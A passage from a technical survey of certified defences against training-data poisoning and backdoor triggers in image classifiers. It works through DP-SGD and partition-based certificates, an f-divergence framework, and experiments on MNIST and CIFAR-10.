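1. For each random component, find a pair of distributions, one for clean data and one for attacked data, that are at least as easy to tell apart as any pair an allowed attack could produce. Privacy researchers call this a dominating pair.
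2. Calculate the distribution of the privacy loss for each pair and round the losses to a grid of values.
3. Combine the distributions by convolution.
4. Calculate δ(ε) from the result and check the certification condition.

If all the components are Gaussian, no grid is needed, because the losses are normally distributed and so is their sum. Lyu and colleagues used trade-off functions to certify smoothed classifiers in 2024. For most combinations with non-Gaussian components, there is no known formula for the combined trade-off function, but the grid makes it computable. Rounding is safe because the software, Google's differential privacy library, returns an upper bound on the combined δ(ε).

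### DP-SGD with noise on the test input

DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is a method of training neural networks that limits the influence of each training example. Every training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch that includes each training example with probability λ.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that example.
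3. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the limit, and use the result to update the parameters.

A poisoned example is used in only a small share of the training steps, and in each of those it can shift the sum of gradients by at most the clipping limit, however the attacker has altered it. The certificate therefore covers false labels and completely rewritten examples, as bagging's does. To cover triggers as well, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the test input, and the certificate then holds for triggers up to a certain Euclidean length.

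The attacker may add or remove up to R training examples. (R stands for a number of examples here, not a percentage.) Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition. Suppose the attacker removes r₋ examples and adds r₊. In the worst case, each removed example in the clean batch shifts the sum by one unit, the length limit, in some direction, and each added example in the attacked batch shifts it by one unit in the opposite direction. The dominating pair for one step is then

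clean data: Σ Binom(i; r₋, λ) · N(i, σ²), summed over i from 0 to r₋,

attacked data: Σ Binom(j; r₊, λ) · N(−j, σ²), summed over j from 0 to r₊,

where N(i, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean i and standard deviation σ.

Saxena and colleagues check every split of R into additions and removals separately, because the splits have different profiles, and take the worst final result. A single profile built from the largest δ(ε) among all the splits at each ε can describe an attack stronger than any the attacker could make, because the largest value may come from mostly additions at one ε and mostly removals at another. For one training step and 100 changes, they show that checking the splits separately gives a strictly better trade-off function than using the combined profile. They also prove that no better certificate is possible for DP-SGD under additions and removals if one treats the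 rest of the procedure as a black box.

That result concerns the noisy gradient sums from all the training steps. A real prediction depends only on the final model, which contains less information than those sums, so the prediction may withstand more poisoning than the certificate guarantees.

### How many poisoned examples DP-SGD can cover

The exact calculation is numerical, but an approximation shows what the radius depends on. Saxena and colleagues observe that at their settings, a training step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/λ. Suppose the training set has n examples, the average batch has B, and training makes E passes over the data (epochs). There are then E·n/B steps. Under this approximation, a two-class prediction with vote share p is safe against a trigger-less attack if

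R < Φ⁻¹(p) · σ · √(n/(B·E)).

In the MNIST experiments, n = 60,000, σ = 3, B = 128 and E = 8, so the limit is about 23·Φ⁻¹(p). For a vote share of 0.95, the limit is about 38 additions or removals. If 1,000 models vote unanimously, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.993 and the limit is about 57, or 0.09% of the training set.

By contrast, applying the steps' bounds one after another would not certify even one added image, because such an image can change up to 0.028% of the votes in each step, which adds up to 106% over 3,750 steps.

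By the same formula, DP-SGD's radius grows by a factor of about 3.2 when the training set is ten times larger and the batch size, number of epochs and vote share stay the same. Bagging's radius would grow tenfold, while RAB's would not change. Longer training lowers DP-SGD's radius because each poisoned example takes part in more steps. Going from 8 epochs to 15 reduces it by about 27%, unless the models also become more unanimous.

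A trigger in the test input uses up part of the same guarantee. In the Gaussian approximation, the squared effects of poisoning and the trigger add together, as in RAB's general theorem. At a vote share of 0.95, a trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the test noise lowers the limit from about 38 examples to about 30.

### Partitions with noise on the test input

Saxena and colleagues also combine test noise with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which trains one model on each of N separate parts of the training set. To fit DPA into the framework, they treat it as a procedure that picks one of the N parts uniformly at random and trains a model on it. A label's probability is then the fraction of the N models that vote for it.

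If the attacker changes R of the parts, the procedure picks a changed part with probability R/N. The certificate assumes that a changed part reveals the attack with certainty, so the privacy loss is infinite. With probability 1 − R/N the part is unchanged, and only the trigger can make a difference. If δ_b(ε) is the privacy profile of the test noise, the combined profile is

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

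The trade-off function also has a formula, so the defender needs no grid. If f_b is the trade-off function of the test noise, the winner's share after the attack is at least

(1 − R/N) · f_b((1 − p)/(1 − R/N)),

provided that 1 − p is at most 1 − R/N. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a trigger of length ‖Ω‖, f_b(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − ‖Ω‖/σ).

Suppose there are N = 100 models and two classes, and the winning class gets 95% of the votes on noisy copies of the clean input. The trigger's length equals the standard deviation of the noise, and the attacker has changed 10 parts. In the worst case, the 10 affected models all voted for the winner before the attack, so the winner loses 10% of all votes. The 5% of votes for the other class then all came from the remaining 90 models, which leaves the winner with 94.44% of those models' votes. The trigger can lower this share to 72.3%. The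 winner keeps at least 0.9 × 72.3%, or about 65%, of all votes, which is enough for a certificate.

The privacy profile gives the same result. At ε = 0, δ_b is 0.383 and the combined δ is 0.445, so the bound is 0.505. The bound is highest at ε ≈ −1.09, where δ_b is 0.702 and the combined δ is 0.732. Since e^ε is about 0.335 there, the bound is (0.95 − 0.732) / 0.335, or about 0.65.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of changed parts. The third column subtracts the two worst cases one after the other.

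| Changed parts | No trigger | Trigger, bounds applied separately | Trigger, combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.540 | 0.563 |
| 27 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.501 |
| 30 | 0.650 | 0.440 | 0.475 |

With 30 changed parts, the bound is below one half and the certificate fails. The combined bound covers up to 27 changed parts, compared with 24 for the separate bounds. The improvement is small because there are only two components. Without a trigger, the certificate reduces to DPA's rule and covers about 45 changed parts, so protecting against this trigger reduces the radius by about 40%.

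The formula is stated for R insertions, deletions or substitutions of training examples, and its proof assumes that each one changes at most one part. Under Levine and Feizi's hash rule, that holds for insertions and deletions, but a substitution must count as two changes. The 27 changes in the example therefore cover 27 insertions or deletions, but only 13 substitutions.

Adding test noise also makes DPA's certificate probabilistic, but sampling takes little compute. Once the N models are trained, each vote requires only one run of one model on a noisy copy of the input, whereas DP-SGD requires training a new model for every independent vote.

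Empirical tests, which give no certificates, also support splitting the data. In 2024, Razmi, Lou and Xiong compared how well several differentially private training methods defend against backdoors. One of them, PATE, trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a final model. The researchers found PATE effective and attributed this to the bagging structure of the teachers rather than to the noise.

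### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Saxena and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting every model from a ResNet18 that others had trained on ImageNet. As in Jia and colleagues' test with Inception-v3, the certificates assume that the pretrained network has no backdoor.

DP-SGD used a noise level of σ = 3 and an average batch size of 128. The defender calculated each example's gradient from 50 randomly altered copies, which improves the accuracy of private training. The network's normalization layers stayed fixed at their ImageNet values, because otherwise one poisoned image could affect how the network processed the rest of its batch. The DPA models trained on images with the same amount of noise as the test input.

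Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with DPA in tests without a trigger, where the attacker could add or remove training examples. The main comparison used 8 epochs of DP-SGD, and further tests used 10, 12 and 15. DPA split the training data into 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 for MNIST. They present the results only as curves and report that their analysis of DP-SGD certifies more than an earlier one based on Rényi divergences, another measure of the difference between distributions. DPA can certify at most 50, 75 or 100 insertions or deletions with these numbers of parts, even when the vote is unanimous. By the Gaussian approximation, DP-SGD with 8 epochs has a similar limit on CIFAR-10, about 52 if 1,000 models all agree.

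The comparison also uncovered an error in the earlier analysis, which assumed that changing r training examples shifts the sum of the gradients by at most one length limit. That is true only for a single example. For r examples the maximum shift is r times the limit, so against ten changes the noise is effectively a tenth as strong as the earlier certificate assumed. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version and included it as a second baseline.

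For backdoor attacks, they first combined additions and removals of training examples with a trigger of limited Euclidean length. They compared 10 epochs of DP-SGD with 100 DPA models on CIFAR-10, and 8 epochs with 100 and 130 DPA models on MNIST. They plotted certified accuracy against the number of changed training examples for several trigger sizes.

Another experiment on MNIST limited how much the attacker could change each training image. The defender added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every training image before DP-SGD, and the certificate covered a trigger of length 0.2 in the test image. The aim, as in BagFlip, was to count a small change to an image as less than a complete replacement.

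The theorem behind this experiment multiplies DP-SGD's privacy profile by a weight between 0 and 1, which measures how easily one can detect the attacker's change through the noise. If the attacker changes one image by an amount equal to the noise's standard deviation, the weight is 0.38. The proof uses the same weight however many images the attacker changes. But if ten images each change by this amount, the total change is √10 times as large, and the same argument gives a weight of 0.89. The published weight is valid if the limit on the size of the change applies to all the images together, but the experiment applies the limit to each image separately. Its certified accuracies may therefore be too high when the attacker alters many images.

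The triggers in this experiment are also faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.2 lets the attacker change one pixel by a fifth of its range. Changing a pixel from black to white has length 1, five times the standard deviation of the noise. Even with clean training data, certifying a prediction against that change would require a vote share above 99.99997%, which would take about 24 million unanimous votes to establish. Stronger noise would reduce the number of votes needed, but the models would have to recognize noisier images.

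Saxena and colleagues state three limitations. Certifying DP-SGD requires many trained models, although the defender can train them in advance and in parallel. Checking each split of additions and removals separately takes R + 1 calculations for a radius of R. The guarantees can also reduce accuracy, as in other certified defences. The paper does not report the number of models or the confidence level used in the experiments.

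Saxena and colleagues did not include BagFlip as a baseline in their experiments. They mention it among earlier certificates for joint attacks, which they describe as limited to specific attacks and discrete features. A direct comparison would need the same measure of trigger size for both methods, because BagFlip counts changed features in the test input, whereas their experiments limit the trigger's Euclidean length.

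## One certificate for many kinds of noise: the f-divergence framework

A defender who wants to replace BagFlip's flips with Gaussian noise, or to limit the attacker differently, has to derive a new certificate by hand. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea presented a framework that builds the certificate from separate calculations for subsampling, feature noise, label noise and noise on the test input.

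Saxena and colleagues pursued a similar aim five months earlier. They start from training procedures with a known privacy guarantee, such as DP-SGD, whereas Rose and Oprea assume nothing about the training procedure and randomize only the data, as BagFlip does.

### Four budgets and one recipe

The defender describes the attacker with four separate limits:

- the number r of training examples the attacker may replace
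- how far the attacker may change the features of each of these examples
- whether the attacker may also change their labels
- how far the attacker may change the test input.

The defender also chooses how to measure a change to the features, for example by the number of changed features or by Euclidean length. The attacker may replace training examples but not insert or delete them.

The defence follows the same steps as BagFlip, but the defender can choose how to subsample, which noise to apply to the features and the test input, and which to apply to the labels. Several earlier defences are special cases.

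| Defence | What the attacker may change | Subsampling | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Everything in r training examples | Random bags | None |
| LabelFlip | The labels of r training examples | None | Label flips |
| BagFlip | A few features or labels in r training examples, and a few features of the test input | Random bags | Flips |
| RAB | The whole training set, up to a total Euclidean length | None | Gaussian |

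RAB's limit on the total change does not fit the four budgets exactly, because the attacker can spread the change over every training example. The calculation below still gives RAB's certificate.

With four budgets, a single certified radius no longer describes the guarantee. A vote that withstands 600 poisoned examples and no trigger may withstand only 300 when there is also a trigger. Rose and Oprea therefore treat the result as a region containing every combination of budgets that cannot change the prediction.

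### Measuring how much an attack changes the data

The Neyman–Pearson calculation becomes very hard when the defence combines Gaussian noise with random bags. A bag of 100 MNIST images can come from 60,000¹⁰⁰ different draws, and each draw has its own Gaussian density. To find the likelihood ratio of one noisy bag, the defender would have to sum over all these densities once for the clean data and once for the attacked data.

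Rose and Oprea instead use f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. For each outcome, one divides its probability on attacked data by its probability on clean data, applies a function f to the result, and averages over the clean data:

D_f = Σ P_clean(o) · f(P_attacked(o) / P_clean(o)), summed over all outcomes o.

The function f must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Choosing f(u) = ½·|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the most the attack can change the probability of any event. Choosing f(u) = u·ln u gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

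In the earlier four-outcome example, the attack shifts 0.3 of the probability from one outcome to another, so the total variation distance is 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.3·ln 4, or about 0.42.

### From a divergence to a certificate

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) showed how to turn such numbers into a certificate against evasion attacks. The method works for any kind of noise and needs only the model's predictions.

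Every vote depends only on the noisy data. If an attack changes the distribution of the noisy data by at most τ, it therefore changes the distribution of the votes by at most τ as well. Let p_A be the winner's vote share on clean data, p_B the runner-up's and p_C the share of all other labels, and let q_A, q_B and q_C be the shares after the attack. The defender solves the following problem:

minimize q_A − q_B, where q_A, q_B and q_C are at least zero and add up to 1,

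subject to D_f(q‖p) ≤ τ for each divergence the defender has calculated.

If the minimum is above zero, the winner stays ahead under every allowed attack. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably, and it has only three unknowns regardless of the size of the training set.

For total variation, the worst attack moves a share τ of the votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if p_A − p_B > 2τ. In bagging, τ is the probability that a bag contains a poisoned example, and the condition is the same one that Jia and colleagues proved.

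The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of divergence, however. In the four-outcome example with a clean vote share of 0.95, total variation guarantees that the winner keeps at least 0.65 of the votes, and KL divergence about 0.66. The best possible guarantee is 0.8, which the hockey-stick divergences, also used by Saxena and colleagues, reach. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that hockey-stick divergences always give the best possible bound if the defender knows only the vote shares and can calculate the divergences exactly.

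### Pairing the bags

The defender still needs a value of τ for the full mixture of bags and noise. Rose and Oprea obtain it by pairing each clean bag with the attacked bag drawn from the same positions. For example, if the draw picks positions 7, 500 and 12,000, they compare the noisy versions of the original examples at these positions with the noisy versions of the examples there after the attack.

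The two bags in each pair are equally likely to be drawn, because the attacker does not influence the draw. Since f is convex, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence within the pairs.

There are still nᵏ pairs, but the divergence within a pair depends on only one thing, the number c of poisoned examples in the bag. Grouping the pairs by c leaves k + 1 terms:

τ = Σ Binom(c; k, r/n) · δ(c), summed over c from 0 to k,

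where δ(c) is the largest divergence that the attacker can cause in a bag with c poisoned examples.

For Gaussian noise, δ(c) depends only on the Euclidean length of the total change divided by σ. If the attacker changes each poisoned example by a length of ε and adds a trigger of length ‖Ω‖ to the test input, this distance is

√(c·ε² + ‖Ω‖²)/σ.

The total variation between two Gaussian clouds at distance t is 2·Φ(t/2) − 1.

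Averaging over the pairs can overstate the attacker's power because it gives the same result as giving the worst-case learner the positions the defender drew. BagFlip's certificate may understate its robustness for the same reason. Without noise, averaging doesn't overstate the attacker's power if all the training examples are different, because the examples in a bag already reveal their positions.

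### A Gaussian example

Suppose a defender trains on MNIST with bags of k = 100 images and Gaussian noise of σ = 1. The attacker has poisoned 1% of the training images, changing each by a Euclidean length of 1, enough to turn one black pixel white. The table shows the total variation for each number of poisoned images in the bag, without a trigger and with a trigger of length 1 in the test image.

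| Poisoned images in the bag | Probability | Total variation, no trigger | Total variation, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0.383 | 0.521 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.521 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.614 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.683 | 0.736 |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 0.744 | 0.785 |
| Weighted average | | 0.288 | 0.501 |

Without noise, every bag with a poisoned image would count as 1, and the average would be 0.634, the probability that a bag contains at least one. Noise cuts the average by more than half because most bags contain only one or two poisoned images, and it partly hides their alterations.

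Suppose there are two classes and the winner has a vote share of 0.95 on clean data. Against the attack without a trigger, the winner keeps at least 0.95 − 0.288, or about 0.66, so the certificate holds. With bagging alone, the guaranteed share is 0.32 and the certificate fails.

With the trigger, total variation guarantees the winner only 0.95 − 0.501, or about 0.45. Even if the vote were unanimous, the guarantee would be 0.499, just short of one half, so this bound cannot certify any prediction against the backdoor attack.

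### Why the hockey-stick bound is tighter

Total variation fails here because it allows a worst case that the observed votes rule out. To gain 0.501 of the votes, the rival would need to win every noisy copy that is more likely under attack than on clean data. These copies make up 75% of the attacked data, but also 25% of the clean data. The winner's clean vote share is 0.95, so the rival won only 5% of the clean copies.

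The hockey-stick divergence takes this into account by giving clean probabilities a weight w. Let H(w) be the largest possible value, over all sets of noisy copies, of the set's attacked probability minus w times its clean probability. If the rival wins a share 1 − p on clean data, it wins at most

H(w) + w·(1 − p)

after the attack. This holds for every w, so the defender can choose the one that gives the lowest value. Total variation is the case w = 1.

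In the example with the trigger, w = 3.5 is close to the best choice. H(3.5) is about 0.224, so the rival gets at most 0.224 + 3.5 × 0.05, or about 0.40. The winner keeps at least 0.60, so the certificate holds. In the worst case, the rival now wins the copies that the attack makes at least 3.5 times as likely. These are about 5% of the clean data and 40% of the attacked data.

| Defence and attack | Winner's share after the attack, total variation | Winner's share after the attack, best hockey-stick bound |
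|---|---|---|
| Bagging alone, no trigger | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Bagging with noise, no trigger | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Bagging with noise, trigger of length 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

With the hockey-stick bound, the defender can certify a prediction against the backdoor attack if the winning label gets more than about 91.5% of the votes. For bagging alone, the two bounds agree, because every bag is either equally likely before and after the attack or possible only before or only after it.

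### What the framework changes for BagFlip

BagFlip's certificate follows from the same formula, with random flips in place of Gaussian noise. The earlier example had k = 100, ρ = 0.8, 1% poisoning and one altered pixel in each poisoned image and in the test image. At w = 4, only outcomes with t ≥ 2 contribute to H(w), which is about 32.4%. The rival stays below 50% only if its clean share is below (50 − 32.4)/4, or 4.4%. The winner therefore needs a vote share of 95.6%, the same as before.

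Rose and Oprea also replace BagFlip's recurrence with a direct formula. On clean data, each feature the attacker has altered lowers t by one with probability ρ, raises it by one with probability γ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A bag with c poisoned examples therefore gives a random walk of (c + 1)·s steps, whose probabilities have a standard formula. This formula leaves out unaltered features, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of pixels. The defender can also calculate certificates for many values of s in parallel.

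The framework also removes BagFlip's requirement that labels and features have the same number of possible values and the same noise. With separate label noise, a defender can certify black-and-white images of all ten digits against attacks that change both pixels and labels. On data that meet BagFlip's requirement, allowing s − 1 changed features and a changed label gives the same certificate as BagFlip's limit of s changes across features and label.

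The noise can also differ between features. If a dataset contains both measurements and categories, the defender could add Gaussian noise to the measurements and randomly flip the categories. The combined hockey-stick divergence is then a weighted sum of Gaussian hockey-stick divergences at different values of w, because each category, flipped or not, multiplies the likelihood ratio by a known factor.

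### Other kinds of noise

For each new type of noise, the defender has to find the worst attack, meaning the one that makes clean and attacked data easiest to tell apart. With Gaussian noise, this is any attack that uses the full Euclidean budget, whichever pixels it changes. For other types of noise, the worst attack depends on what kind of limit the defender assumes on the attacker's changes.

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. If the budget limits the total change across an example's features, the worst attack puts the whole change into one feature. If it limits the change to any single feature, the worst attack changes every feature by the maximum. Under a Euclidean limit, no single attack is worst for every weight w, so Rose and Oprea assume a stronger attacker than the limit allows, which keeps the certificate valid but makes it looser. For a 784-pixel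 image, they assume that the attacker can change 28 pixels by the full budget each, although a real attacker could change only one pixel that much.

Uniform noise gives every value within a fixed range the same probability, so a noisy copy is either equally likely under clean and attacked data or possible under only one of them. As with bagging, total variation alone therefore gives the best bound.

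Rose and Oprea compared Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise on MNIST in trigger-less attacks that left the labels intact. They used bags of 100 images and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and chose the budgets so that each allowed the same maximum Euclidean length. Gaussian noise was generally the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the sum of the changes was limited and the poisoning fraction was below about 1.2%. Under the same limit, Laplace noise slightly outperformed Gaussian noise at poisoning fractions of about 1.5% and above.

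### When noise is worth adding

In these tests, plain bagging had the highest accuracy without poisoning, so noise helps only if it lowers the required vote share enough to make up for the lost accuracy. This reduction depends strongly on the size of the attacker's changes. The table shows the total variation bound, the best bound in these cases, for the experiment's bag size and noise level at a poisoning fraction of 0.5%.

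| Change to each poisoned image | Vote share required |
|---|---|
| Length 1, with noise | 78.5% |
| Length 2, with noise | 88.0% |
| Any change, bagging alone | 89.4% |

The noise lowers the requirement by almost 11 percentage points at length 1, but by less than 1.5 points at length 2, since a change four times the standard deviation of the noise is easy to detect. The experiments match this calculation. With a budget of 1 on MNIST, the certified radius was substantially larger than with bagging, but with a budget of 2, it was only slightly larger.

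A length of 2 lets the attacker change four pixels from black to white. Rose and Oprea recommend plain bagging against larger changes, although it does not cover a trigger.

### Noise on the labels

Rose and Oprea next allowed the attacker to change both the features and the label of each poisoned example, but not the test input. The label noise kept the correct label with probability 0.9. The feature budget was 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

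Adding noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks, which were telling the digit 1 from 7 and aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. On the digits, with strong feature noise and label noise, some certificates covered poisoning fractions up to 3.5%. Plain bagging with the same bag size of 30 cannot certify more than about 2.3%, even if all the models agree.

One reason, already noted for BagFlip, is that a wrong label does far more damage than wrong pixels. Another comes from the arithmetic of the certificate. With two classes, label noise changes a clean label to the attacker's choice 10% of the time. With ten classes, the same 10% is spread over nine wrong labels, so the attacker's choice appears only 1.1% of the time. An example that the attacker has relabelled keeps the attacker's label 90% of the time in both cases. The attack therefore makes this label 9 times as likely with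 two classes and 81 times as likely with ten.

For a bag with one poisoned image, σ = 1 and a change of length 1, the total variation is 0.38 if the label is intact. If the attacker also changes the label, the total variation rises to 0.80 with two classes and 0.92 with ten. Bagging assumes a value of 1, so with ten classes the noise hides very little of the attack while still corrupting a tenth of the labels.

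The framework can therefore certify against ten-class dirty-label attacks that BagFlip cannot handle, but in these trigger-less experiments bagging without noise did at least as well.

### Results for backdoor attacks

In the backdoor experiments, the attacker could change the features of r training examples and the test input, but no labels. The change to each image could have a Euclidean length of at most 1 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task, and used a confidence level of 99.9% for the whole test set.

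On the digits 1 and 7, their method kept certified accuracy above 45% at a poisoning fraction of 2% (260 of the 13,007 training images). RAB gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5%.

Most of the difference comes from subsampling. RAB trains every model on all 260 poisoned images, so the noise has to mask a change of length √261, or about 16, including the trigger. A bag of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, so the length including the trigger is √3, or about 1.7. With σ = 1, the hockey-stick bound then requires a vote share of about 95.4%. Under RAB's formula, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models could certify robustness to only seven poisoned images and the trigger, or about 0.05% of the training set.

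RAB is therefore a weak baseline at these poisoning fractions, and it is the only earlier defence in the backdoor comparison. BagFlip's published score on the same digits, 4% at a poisoning fraction of 1%, is not directly comparable because the attacker in that test could also change labels. The 45% also comes from ten times as many models as BagFlip used. For the full MNIST test set, the extra models raise the lower bound for a unanimous vote from 98.2% to 99.8%.

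The triggers are still very small. A length of 1 covers one pixel changed from black to white, or a faint pattern that changes all 784 pixels by 1/28 of their range. A length of 0.5 does not even cover a full-range change to one colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The backdoor experiments leave labels intact, so they also exclude standard BadNets attacks. The theory covers an attacker who changes training images, their labels and the test input together, but Rose and Oprea did not test this combination.

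### Limits and open problems

The defender has to train thousands of models, as with BagFlip. Rose and Oprea reduce the time by training many of them in parallel. They suggest that future methods might use exact formulas for particular types of model, as RAB does for nearest neighbours.

Like the earlier model-agnostic certificates, this one uses only the votes and no other information about the dataset or the learner. Rose and Oprea suggest that using properties of the data or the training procedure could give stronger guarantees.

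The best combination of noise and subsampling is also unknown. The trigger-less tests used the same bag size with and without noise, so they do not show whether plain bagging with smaller bags would have done as well. The framework gives the required vote share for any bag size and noise level, but the defender must train the models to find out how many predictions reach it.
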